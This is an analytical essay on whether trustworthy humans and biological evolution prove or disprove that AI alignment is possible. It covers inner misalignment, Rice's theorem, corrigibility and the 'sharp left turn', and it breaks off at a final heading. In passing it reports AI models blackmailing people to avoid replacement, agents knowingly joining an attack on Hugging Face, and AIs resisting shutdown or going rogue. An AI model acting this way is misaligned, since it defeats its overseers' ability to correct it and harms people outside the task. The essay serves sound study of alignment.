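# Humans and evolution as existence proofs for or against the possibility of AI alignment

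## The two examples and the terms needed to weigh them

An AI is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what the people it serves intend or value. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build an aligned AI that is far more capable than its makers. No such AI exists to examine, so both camps have looked for evidence in existing minds. Two examples come up often: trustworthy people and biological evolution.

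The argument from trustworthy people starts with the fact that some people look after others who could neither check on them nor repay them. Those people are physical systems, and some physical process made them that way. So a physical process can make a mind that is both intelligent and good to others, and an AI with such a mind must be possible too. This is an existence proof, meaning an argument that something is possible because at least one instance of it exists.

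People also cite evolution as evidence against the possibility of alignment. The blogger dynomight describes a common version of this argument in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. Evolution favoured whatever made our ancestors reproduce, and it did this by shaping what feels good. People now pursue what feels good and have fewer and fewer children. So the one known attempt to fit a general intelligence to a goal failed once the environment changed. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used the same example to explain their main concepts in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" but did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

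Both arguments use humans as evidence, and sometimes the same person. A nurse who has no children and has never cheated a patient in thirty years is a success under the first argument and a failure under the second. Both arguments are accurate about her, but they differ over whose aims hers ought to match.

### Signals, proxies and goals

Definitions of alignment differ in what they require of an AI. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, require its goals to match human values or interests. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, require it to behave as humans prefer. The wording matters even in everyday cases. If a traveller tells an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon and it books one with a nineteen-hour layover, it has followed the instruction but missed the intention, so it is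 slightly misaligned.

A training signal is the measure by which a process adjusts or selects minds. School marks are a familiar example: pupils tend to keep the habits that raise their marks and drop the ones that lower them. For an AI, the signal is a number, either a reward to increase or an error (the "loss") to reduce. For a species under natural selection, it is reproductive success. The signal can be a poor measure of what the designers want. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which human feedback was meant to teach an AI to grab a ball with a claw. The AI instead learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human supervisors.

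A proxy is something a mind wants that accompanied the training signal during training but may not accompany it later. Sweetness is the usual example. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a digest of a 2025 book on AI risk, says that prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but selection left their descendants enjoying the taste of sugar, and people can now make things that satisfy that taste without providing any of the nutrition.

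Inner misalignment is when a trained mind pursues a goal other than the one its training signal measured. For example, an owner might give a dog a biscuit whenever it comes when called, but always call from the kitchen. The dog may have learned to run to the kitchen rather than to the owner, in which case it won't come when called in the park. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of an AI that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door during training happens to be red. An AI that seeks doors and an AI that seeks red things earn the same score in those mazes, so the score can't distinguish them. They behave differently only when the doors are blue and something else is red. The reward in the maze is correct, unlike the human ratings in the claw example, but the AI can still learn the wrong goal.

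A mind's generalization is how it behaves in situations unlike those it was trained in. Someone who learned to drive in a quiet village and then moves to Naples has to generalize. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways generalization can fail. The mind may become incompetent, like a driver who stalls at every junction, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Their example of the second failure comes from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an AI for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key in sight worked well. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the AI kept skilfully collecting keys it didn't need.

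### Counting genetic fitness

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's contribution to the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' reproduction. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the measure in the 1960s. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, the calculation starts with the number of offspring an individual would have without social interaction, then adds the individual's effects on everyone's offspring numbers, including its own, each weighted by relatedness. An individual's relatedness is 1 to itself, one-half to a full sibling, and 0 to a random member of the population.

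Say Maria has two children. She also spends years helping her brother, who thanks to her raises two more children than he otherwise would have. Her total is

2 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 3.

The half is there because a nephew carries, on average, half as many of her genes by recent descent as a child of her own does. Children whom her brother would have had anyway add nothing. Now suppose Maria has a third child, and only because her mother minded the first two. Hamilton's method credits that child to the mother's account, so Maria's total stays at 3. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, give the reason: each child should count only once, and double counting leads to wrong predictions about what selection favours. (Help that everybody in the population gets is different. It belongs in the baseline, and nobody subtracts it.)

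By the same arithmetic, if Maria had one fewer child because she helped her brother, selection would favour the help only if he had more than two extra children as a result. In general, selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the number of extra children the relative has, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule.

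Biologists still disagree about how to calculate inclusive fitness. Fromhage and colleagues have proposed a rival measure that adds back the help an individual receives, and Wild and West reject it. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that Hamilton's sum only makes sense if the effects of different individuals add up. Birch thinks this is unlikely to be exactly true in real populations, though approximately true when selection is weak in a particular way. Under either measure, fitness is a quantity that biologists calculate. Selection leads organisms to look as if someone had designed them to maximize it, but they don't have to want it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, imagines creatures that do want to maximize their fitness. They would eat because they had reasoned that food was necessary for reproducing, and would give up candy as soon as it interfered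 with reproducing.

### From selection to adult values

Several steps lie between that tally and what the nurse cares about. Natural selection acts on genomes, making variants more common when they lead their carriers to leave more copies. Writers often say that evolution "tried" to do something, which dynomight defends as shorthand for this process, with no agent behind it. A genome then builds a brain with inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of warmth or of company. From birth on, prediction errors and those rewards drive the brain's learning. This "within-lifetime learning" eventually produces an adult with values.

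So the chain has two training signals. Reproductive success adjusts genomes across generations, and inborn rewards help adjust one brain over its lifetime. Quintin Pope writes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that each brain starts learning from scratch and takes billions of learning steps before selection takes one. Death then erases what the brain learned, except for what is passed on through culture.

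To picture the second half of the chain, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026). The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its output is more or less random at first and becomes useful only through experience. The steering part, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genome and, among other things, sends rewards to the learning part. On this account, people and squirrels have roughly similar learning machinery, and squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status largely because their steering parts reward different things.

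The steering part could not simply reward reproduction. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk explains that such a signal would arrive far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution produced intermediate rewards for eating, playing, exploring and bonding. These rewards are the proxies in the human case. They are not all crude appetites. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) includes compassion and curiosity among the inborn drives, along with hunger and thirst.

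An inborn drive is still far from an adult's goal. Nobody is born wanting to get out of debt, and nothing in the brainstem represents debt. According to Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that circuits within the learning part learn to predict what the steering part is about to do, which ties learned ideas to inborn reactions. Laughter is one of the better worked-out cases. A baby laughs when there is a hint of danger but it is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A circuit that learns to predict the laugh gradually responds to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, and eventually to jokes. Shame, pride and sympathy would develop in a similar way.

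Cell counts give some support to the division of the brain into a steering part and a learning part. Chen and Macosko review recent atlases of the whole mouse brain and report that most distinct types of neuron sit in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but repeat a small set of types. One would expect this if the genome specifies the steering part in detail and a general-purpose learner for the rest. But Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the concept, so their review is not quite independent confirmation, and a census of cell types does not show how a value forms. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The broader claim that the genome sets inborn rewards, which then shape learned values, depends on much less than the full theory does.

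### Four relations that share one name

People in this debate have used "alignment" for at least four different relations.

| Relation | What does the shaping | What would count as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution to human | Natural selection over many generations | People pursue, or at least achieve, high inclusive genetic fitness |
| Genome to adult values | Inborn rewards acting on one brain's learning | Adults value the kinds of thing their inborn rewards favour |
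| Person to person | Sympathy, upbringing, norms, institutions | One person reliably serves another's interests |
| Breeder to animal | Human choice of which animals mate | The animal has the temperament the breeder chose |

Each example has advocates who see it as the right model for AI. *Biomimetic alignment* treats the fit between an animal's genes and its nervous system as an alignment problem that evolution may already have solved. Voudouris and colleagues write that social norms and institutional structures make delegation to human agents "tolerably safe".

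Many disputes arise when someone reaches a verdict about one relation and applies it to another, changing the subject without notice. Parents' love for their children is an example. Nate Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, suggests that parents would probably still love a child who somehow gave up having a genome. If so, they are not pursuing genetic fitness, and their love is at best a near miss as a case of evolution-to-human alignment. As a case of genome-to-values alignment, the same love looks like a success, because an inborn pull toward nurturing has grown into a settled adult value. It is also a success for the child in the person-to-person relation.

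The standard for success can also shift within a single relation. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* holds that human intelligence enormously increased evolution's "utility", judged by how the species has fared. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one side puts humanity's score more than ten thousand times above that of a typical great ape species. The other side answers that people plainly fail to maximize the share of their genes in the next generation, given their opportunities, and often know it. Both claims can be true, since the first is about a species' headcount and the second is about how individuals use their opportunities. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* says that its standard for success is much weaker than its critic may be assuming.

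### What "solvable" can mean

Alignment is solvable in principle if some physically possible system would meet the stated standard of alignment and there is some way to build it, even if no one ever finds it. It is practically tractable if real developers are likely to solve it with the time, knowledge and attempts they have. A safe whose owner has forgotten the combination can be opened in principle, because some combination opens it, but the owner's chance of finding that combination in the time available depends on how many dials the safe has.

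The words "stated standard" matter in that definition because alignment can mean different things. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment is not well defined, because it presumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values, and that any concrete notion of it someone does specify is not solvable. Nobody can assess the second claim without knowing which notion is meant, and two common ones set very different requirements. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown even if its values are imperfect. A sovereign AI has values good enough that people could safely let it act without any correction. Either standard can apply to a modest system or to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

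## What a single example can prove about possibility

"Alignment is impossible" means that no mind in some class meets a stated standard. A single mind that meets the standard refutes the claim, but only if it belongs to that class. For example, a sparrow refutes "nothing heavier than air can fly", but it does not refute "nothing can fly on wings above the atmosphere", which is true.

The nurse who has never cheated a patient in thirty years of work is the same kind of example as the sparrow. She is a general intelligence who reliably serves other people's interests, which disproves the claim that no general intelligence can do so. But she isn't a superintelligence, a product of machine learning or a mind that can rewrite its own workings, so her example doesn't disprove claims that it is impossible for any of those.

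A single failure can't prove that success is impossible, because one failed attempt doesn't imply that every attempt fails. But one exception can refute the claim that enough training on a simple measure always produces a mind that wants that measure. *AGI Ruin* uses evolution as such an exception. The document, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an edited version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The inference is valid provided that people really don't pursue genetic fitness, but it shows only that success isn't automatic.

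### How far the examples should move someone

Few people are certain of these claims, so we can ask how the two examples change their probabilities. To use invented numbers, someone might give 90% to "alignment is possible, even for a superintelligence", 5% to "impossible for any general mind" and 5% to "impossible only above human level". After observing trustworthy people, they update by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to total 100%.

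| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of observing trustworthy people | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | 90% | 0.95 | 0.855 | 94.7% |
| Impossible for any general mind | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Impossible only above human level | 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5.3% |

The total probability of impossibility falls from 10% to about 5.3%, all of it now on "impossible only above human level", which has risen slightly from 5%. Possibility is still 18 times as probable as that hypothesis, because trustworthy people were equally likely under both. So the observation gives someone who worried only about superintelligence no reason to worry less.

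It is also doubtful that anyone still needs to make this update, because people know that trustworthy humans exist before they read about AI. Someone whose 90% estimate already took those humans into account would have put the probability of "impossible for any general mind" near zero from the start, and can't count the same evidence again.

If evolution's failure had an 80% chance of happening under each hypothesis, observing it doesn't change their probabilities. Multiplying the original 90, 5 and 5 by 0.8 and rescaling gives back the same three numbers.

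Evolution's chance of failing is not quite the same in every case. If alignment is impossible for any general mind, evolution was bound to fail, so the chance should be 100%. But even if it is 100% for both kinds of impossibility and 80% if alignment is possible, the total probability of impossibility only rises from 10% to about 12%. A big shift requires believing that evolution would probably have succeeded if alignment were possible. If its chance of failing in that case were 10% instead of 80%, the probability of impossibility would rise to about 53%. It is hard to see why anyone would expect so much of a process with no foresight. Evolution's failure may still be good evidence about how easily training goes wrong, which bears on how tractable alignment is in practice.

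### What "in principle" has to include

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who doubts that alignment is possible, complains that researchers tend to assert "solvable in principle" in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, such as that humans are generally intelligent and can align with other humans. In *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, Ellen asked people who make the claim to explain each term in it. One person answered that alignment is solvable in principle if there are possible worlds where someone solves it, and counted every world that obeys the laws of logic as possible. On that reading, alignment could be solvable in principle even if solving it required a different history, such as one in which Abraham Lincoln survived 1865.

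Showing that something is logically possible is too weak to be of much interest. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible too, but it violates physics, and Ellen suspects that AGI that stays safe for good is the perpetual-motion machine of our time. A useful claim has to be about physically possible systems that some process could produce, and trustworthy people are such systems.

We have no example of an aligned mind above human level, so an optimist has to argue that one is possible without exhibiting it. Mathematicians call this kind of proof nonconstructive. For example, in any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, and we can know this without knowing which two. In 2024, the blogger Roko offered a nonconstructive existence proof of aligned superintelligence.

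1. A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. With *n* bits of memory, there are at most 2^*n* of them.
2. Assume that some pattern of responses, sent out through the computer's screen and cables, would bring about an outcome that meets the standard for alignment. Some program on a large enough computer produces exactly that pattern.
3. Rank all the programs by the outcomes they lead to. Since there are finitely many, at least one program is such that no other beats it.
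4. That program's outcome is at least as good as the one assumed in step 2, so it meets the standard too. If reaching the outcome takes far more than human skill, then the program is, judged by its behaviour, an aligned superintelligence.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption in step 2. A finite set of programs always has a best member, but that member may still not be good enough. Someone who thinks no pattern of responses leads to a lasting good outcome will reject the assumption, and the other steps give them no reason to accept it.

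Such a program may also be too large to build. The easiest one to picture is a table with a response for every possible input. If inputs are just 1,000 bits long, the table needs about 10^301 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. So the argument works only if some much shorter program does equally well. The ranking in step 3 also assumes an agreed way to compare outcomes. Großmann thinks there isn't one, and cites work that uses theorems about combining people's preferences to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand.

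Even if all these problems can be fixed, the proof shows only that the program exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the program among the 2^*n* candidates, or to recognise it once found.

### Rice's theorem

The best-known impossibility result in this area, Rice's theorem (1953), concerns recognising whether a program is aligned. It applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has such a property.

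Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to alignment. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose someone had a perfect alignment checker. They could take any program whose stopping was in doubt and build a new program that runs the old one, throws away the result, and then behaves like a known aligned assistant. If the old program stops, the new one is aligned. If the old program never stops, the new one never gets round to helping anybody, so it fails the check. The alignment checker would therefore settle whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that nothing can do this. (Perhaps a program that stays silent forever should count as aligned, being harmless. In that case, put a known villain in place of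 the assistant and the argument still goes through.)

So a universal test for alignment is impossible, but that doesn't make aligned programs impossible. In fact, Rice's theorem applies only if at least one aligned program exists. If none did, a checker that always answered "no" would be correct every time. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that alignment itself is impossible is therefore contradicting one of its premises.

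No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, but programmers can easily write a program that counts to ten and stops. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems from parts and operations that provably have the desired property. One of their designs puts a judge program between a model and the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. The system therefore never releases an output the judge would reject, whatever happens inside the model, as long as the model always finishes its computation. A cap on running time ensures that it does.

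The weak point is the judge, because a system that answered every question with the same harmless sentence would pass. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. They also point out that a guarantee about single outputs no longer holds when someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, unless the loop is certain to end.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop doesn't solve the verification problem. Exhaustive search can check a single fixed machine, though it may take hopelessly long. Checking that a property holds across all possible finite machines is still undecidable, and an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm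 can determine from a system's current safety whether it will be safe after its next modification, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem applies to rules of self-modification that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A designer could choose a rule that never does this, such as one that accepts a change only with a proof that the program will stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices and reserves the word "general" for systems with unrestricted self-modification. People aren't general by that definition, since nobody can rewrite their own brain at will.

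The paper's worked example doesn't fit its conclusion either. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification cuts every program down so that it answers at most one. This always makes a safe program unsafe, so the result is easy to predict. It is still true that for *some* rules of self-modification, no algorithm can predict whether a safe program will stay safe, but this is a weaker claim than the paper's. The paper also acknowledges that self-modifying systems may be safe and that we lack a way to certify it.

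*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims, with a theorem, that impossibility results for perfect safety still hold when a small rate of error is allowed. But if the original result was about checking systems, the extended one is too. Großmann collects several more results of this type. According to Agarwal, checking alignment over all inputs is undecidable for sufficiently powerful architectures, and no finite set of observations can certify it over an unlimited range of inputs. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, no procedure can decide in general whether an AI's action will cause harm. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions.

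If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, then Rice's theorem applies to people too, and no general procedure can separate trustworthy minds from treacherous ones. Hospitals still manage to employ trustworthy nurses, though they can't be certain about any particular nurse. They can accept that uncertainty because one bad nurse does limited harm. It would be much harder to accept if a single mistake could kill everyone, and in that case the theorems have some practical importance.

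Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has helped catalogue impossibility results about AI, thinks optimists bear the burden of proof. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that controlling AGI is possible in principle. He added that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they invest in solving it. It is reasonable to ask for that check in a field that spends a lot of money. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible, and neither do the theorems above.

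### Control that has to last

Ellen and Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, do claim to have an argument that alignment is impossible, based on how physical machinery changes over long periods. They start with an AI that maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts. The parts and the code that runs on them vary, and every variant has countless small effects on its surroundings. The AI can track only a fraction of these effects, because monitoring all the effects of one component takes many more components, which have effects of their own. Variants whose effects happen to help them last or multiply become more common, whatever the AI intends. Hardware tolerates and requires very different conditions from those that keep a human body alive, so they conclude that the machinery would eventually make the planet suitable for hardware and people would die out. Landry estimates that this would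 take less than 500 years.

One critic replied that an aligned superintelligence would foresee this and act differently. It could, for instance, protect its code with error correction so thorough that copies practically never change. Ellen answers that this assumes what is in dispute. Error correction repairs the kinds of error its designers defined, but new kinds of failure can arise from interactions between correct parts. Another critic argued that nobody needs a method for aligning every superintelligence, since one aligned superintelligence would be enough, and its builders could give it many highly specific constraints.

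Ellen and Landry are right that control is never complete, but as Ellen acknowledges, what matters is whether enough control is possible. That depends on how fast harmful variants spread and how fast correction removes them. Without measurements or bounds for both rates, the argument is a reason to worry but not a proof. The human body faces a similar problem, because cells that divide without restraint outbreed their neighbours. The body doesn't suppress them forever, but it does so well enough for most people to reach old age.

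The existence of trustworthy people can't settle this dispute, because the claims are about systems that operate indefinitely or modify themselves. A person's record of good conduct covers several decades at most. People can change their minds, but they don't redesign their brains or manufacture their own replacement parts.

The human cases suggest what a solution would look like. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting and marriage. Parents never finish adjusting to a changing child, and spouses never finish renegotiating, so the essay infers that alignment isn't the sort of thing anyone solves. One reader objected that a system generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be the solution. That seems right, but the comparison still means that the standard for a long-lived AI has to include staying aligned as circumstances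 and people's values change, not just having good values at release.

### Which standard trustworthy people meet

An example proves only that the standard it meets can be met. Nobody knows whether any human meets the sovereign standard, because no human has ever held uncorrected power on the scale imagined for a sovereign AI. Few of us would give such power to even the kindest person we know. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, imagines having to choose between what Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, and thinks the choice would be close. Even if that's right, it doesn't establish that either would make a safe sovereign.

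People are also poor examples of corrigibility. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed. Those are the closest human equivalents of being shut down and having one's values modified. He adds that humans nonetheless aren't currently aiming to wipe out everyone else. Trustworthy people therefore show only that agents with flawed values, who object to some kinds of correction, can still behave in ways that others can safely rely on when they have ordinary human powers.

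How useful that is depends on how exact an AI's values need to be. Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On his reading, the book argues that training will give AIs a mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would create a world of no value to humans. He accepts that a sovereign AI, one that optimizes the whole future extremely hard, could well produce a worthless result if its values were slightly wrong. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions without resisting shutdown, seizing power or otherwise going rogue, and that this goal tolerates much more error.

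His reason is that the two goals use concepts differently. A program with a slightly odd concept of "cat" may do fine at recognising photos of cats and still produce something bizarre when it tries to create the most cat-like image possible. For Carlsmith, safe instruction-following is like recognising cats, because the AI has to identify certain actions as off limits and not take them. One AI might be motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it actually meets situations where the concepts differ, and the difference leads it to grab power there. Similarly, two honest friends may disagree about what honesty requires in a far-fetched case without either of them being dangerous.

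According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better near-term goal, but they think it will fail too. *AGI Ruin* gives part of the reason. Nearly any goal gives a capable planner a reason to avoid being shut down, because an AI can't bring the coffee if it's dead. MIRI reports that its researchers looked for a consistent design for an agent that would accept shutdown but not try to bring it about, and found none. *AGI Ruin* compares training an AI to be corrigible to taking a system that understands arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special exception, 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson might hold in training and then fail on new problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would have so many more options that it would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training. The unusual cases in which schmonesty differs from honesty would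 then come up all the time.

On this last point, Carlsmith argues that the jump needn't be so large. Developers could raise an AI's capability only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with riskier work. He takes the other objections seriously. An AI that refuses to lie, for example, might find a way to take over without lying. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives, though he thinks it might work.

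Großmann raises the separate difficulty that rare failures add up. If each of 100 million conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of serious failure, about 100 will fail seriously. Carlsmith expects that the many copies that still follow instructions could help deal with the few that don't. This is plausible if failures are scattered, but not if every copy shares a flaw that makes them all fail at once.

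Carlsmith makes a good case that an AI that isn't meant to be sovereign doesn't need exactly the right values. He doesn't show, or claim to show, that developers can meet this lower requirement at superhuman levels. The human example partly supports him, because small differences in conscience rarely lead to catastrophe among people, but people also rarely get the opportunity to take over the world.

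### What the pessimists concede

The best-known pessimists don't believe alignment is impossible. *AGI Ruin* states that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". In it, Yudkowsky imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work. He thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such a simple idea comes from neural networks. Early networks used a formula inside their artificial neurons that worked badly, and researchers took decades to adopt a much simpler one that worked well.

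*AGI Ruin* calls both the sovereign and the corrigible approach "unsolvable" at one point, but the explanation that follows is about what is out of reach on a first try. Yudkowsky also sets a low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that carries out some enormously powerful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem is lethal because the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. He expects that ordinary science would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

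Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is about as optimistic as anyone in the field. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he wrote that alignment increasingly looks solvable, because simple interventions had worked very well on recent models. For example, Anthropic made extra training material to stop its models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate of such behaviour was essentially zero. But Leike also wrote that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved, since current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does. He proposes building an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research and more trustworthy, and letting it work on the harder problem. He argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, such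 an AI could too. Leike assumes here that humans could, which is the possibility claim again.

Yudkowsky and Leike agree that alignment is possible and that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. They disagree about how developers will find out. Leike expects a fairly continuous series of models, each a little more capable than the last, with safeguards that improve along the way. Yudkowsky expects problems that first appear when the system is already too dangerous to correct. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a similar split among other researchers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. One reason he gives is that developers can fail many times and learn from it. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make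 their systems millions of times safer.

Events later in 2026 fit parts of both views. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone intended but joined in anyway, one of them noting that its peers were doing it. Good behaviour in tests evidently does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. But people found out what had happened and could study it, as learning from failure requires. Yudkowsky and Leike disagree about whether people could do the same after a failure by a much more capable system, and no example of an aligned human can settle this.

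## The case from evolution: people do not pursue genetic fitness

If people pursued genetic fitness, evolution would not be an example of training that failed to instil what it selected for. Most writers treat it as obvious that people don't, and it mostly is. But the full argument also makes several other claims, and different critics object to different ones.

1. For a very long time, natural selection shaped human ancestors by one measure, inclusive genetic fitness.
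2. It eventually produced minds that can understand this measure and plan ways to raise it.
3. Those minds mostly don't pursue it. They pursue proxies, such as sweetness, sex and respect.
4. So a process can select minds by some measure, and select hard, without producing minds that want what it measures.
5. AI developers also shape minds by a measure.
6. So an AI may end up wanting something its developers never trained for, and the gap will matter more as the AI becomes more capable.

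The first four claims are about biology. The fifth depends on how closely natural selection resembles machine learning, which is itself disputed, and the sixth is no more certain than the fifth.

### How the argument developed

The claim that people pursue proxies for fitness is older than the debate about AI. Biologists who study animal behaviour have long modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize their fitness. These models are often useful, but few biologists thought that animals had this aim. In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected the idea that minds work this way. In their view, organisms execute adaptations. A bird sits on eggs because it has machinery that makes it sit on egg-like things, and in the past this led to chicks. The machinery keeps running when circumstances change, so some birds will neglect their own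 eggs to sit on an enormous fake one.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this idea and asked why selection hadn't built creatures that care about fitness. Part of his answer is that animals already had other rewards. Reproduction comes too late to teach an animal anything, so selection had accumulated more immediate rewards for eating, nest-building, helping siblings and so on. When human ancestors became able to reason about almost anything, they used this ability to get more of those rewards. A human engineer might then have replaced the rewards with a single aim and a list of facts about what serves it. But selection can't redesign a whole system at once, and reusing the old rewards was a far smaller change.

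Hubinger and colleagues brought the example into the technical literature in 2019 to illustrate inner misalignment. Three years later, Soares added a claim about timing in *A central AI alignment problem*. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not for the sake of fitness, which they couldn't reason about. Humans can reason about fitness, but they didn't start pursuing it. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will similarly, at some point, begin to work well far outside its training, while the good behaviour it showed in training won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, he was elaborating on a point in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

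Soares explains the asymmetry by arguing that an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many tasks, because inaccurate thinking leads to failure at all of them. So an AI that is improving at one task tends to become more competent in general. He sees no comparable pressure toward any particular goal, and a competent mind can pursue almost any goal.

The best-known version of the argument is in the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As AI Frontiers explains, they offer evolution as a warning to anyone who thinks that continually selecting friendly responses will lead to a friendly AI. Their examples include contraception and sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used Oreos and Doritos instead. He said that there had always been a small difference between what people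 enjoyed and what was good for them, and that it became a big one after "a technological upgrade". The book also stresses that the result would have been hard to predict, because someone who knew only that selection favoured eating energy-rich food would hardly have guessed that the eaters' descendants would build factories to make a calorie-free sweetener.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

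Soares later found that people who disputed his use of evolution were often disputing different things. He separated three claims:

- Humans don't literally optimize for genetic fitness, and regularly trade it off against other things they value.
- If an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
- Niceness isn't something that minds arrive at by default, so AIs won't give humanity a decent share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation.

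He hopes that the claim about humans is uncontroversial, and defends it with a thought experiment. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does the same job better by calculation. If you worry that this would make you less attractive, they will adjust your attractiveness to compensate. A mind that cared only about fitness would accept at once. Most of us would refuse, without estimating how many grandchildren we'd have. In a harsher version, which a true fitness maximizer would consider about the best offer imaginable, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a thing that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can.

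The claim about a bad future is much more contested. Soares thinks, as in his book with Yudkowsky, that slightly wrong values lead to a bad future once a powerful enough agent acts on them. Critics reply that any real AI will have limited power and a limited mind, and will live among others who treat it better if they can trust it. They argue that these pressures helped make people fair and honest, and might do the same for an AI. Soares calls this wishful thinking and says the critics misunderstand where human niceness came from.

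Evolution directly supports the claim about humans. It can't establish the other two, because people care little about genetic fitness but haven't got rid of their genes. Concluding that an AI that cared this little about goodness would be a catastrophe requires further assumptions about how much power the AI has and what it would do with it.

### Do small families serve fitness after all?

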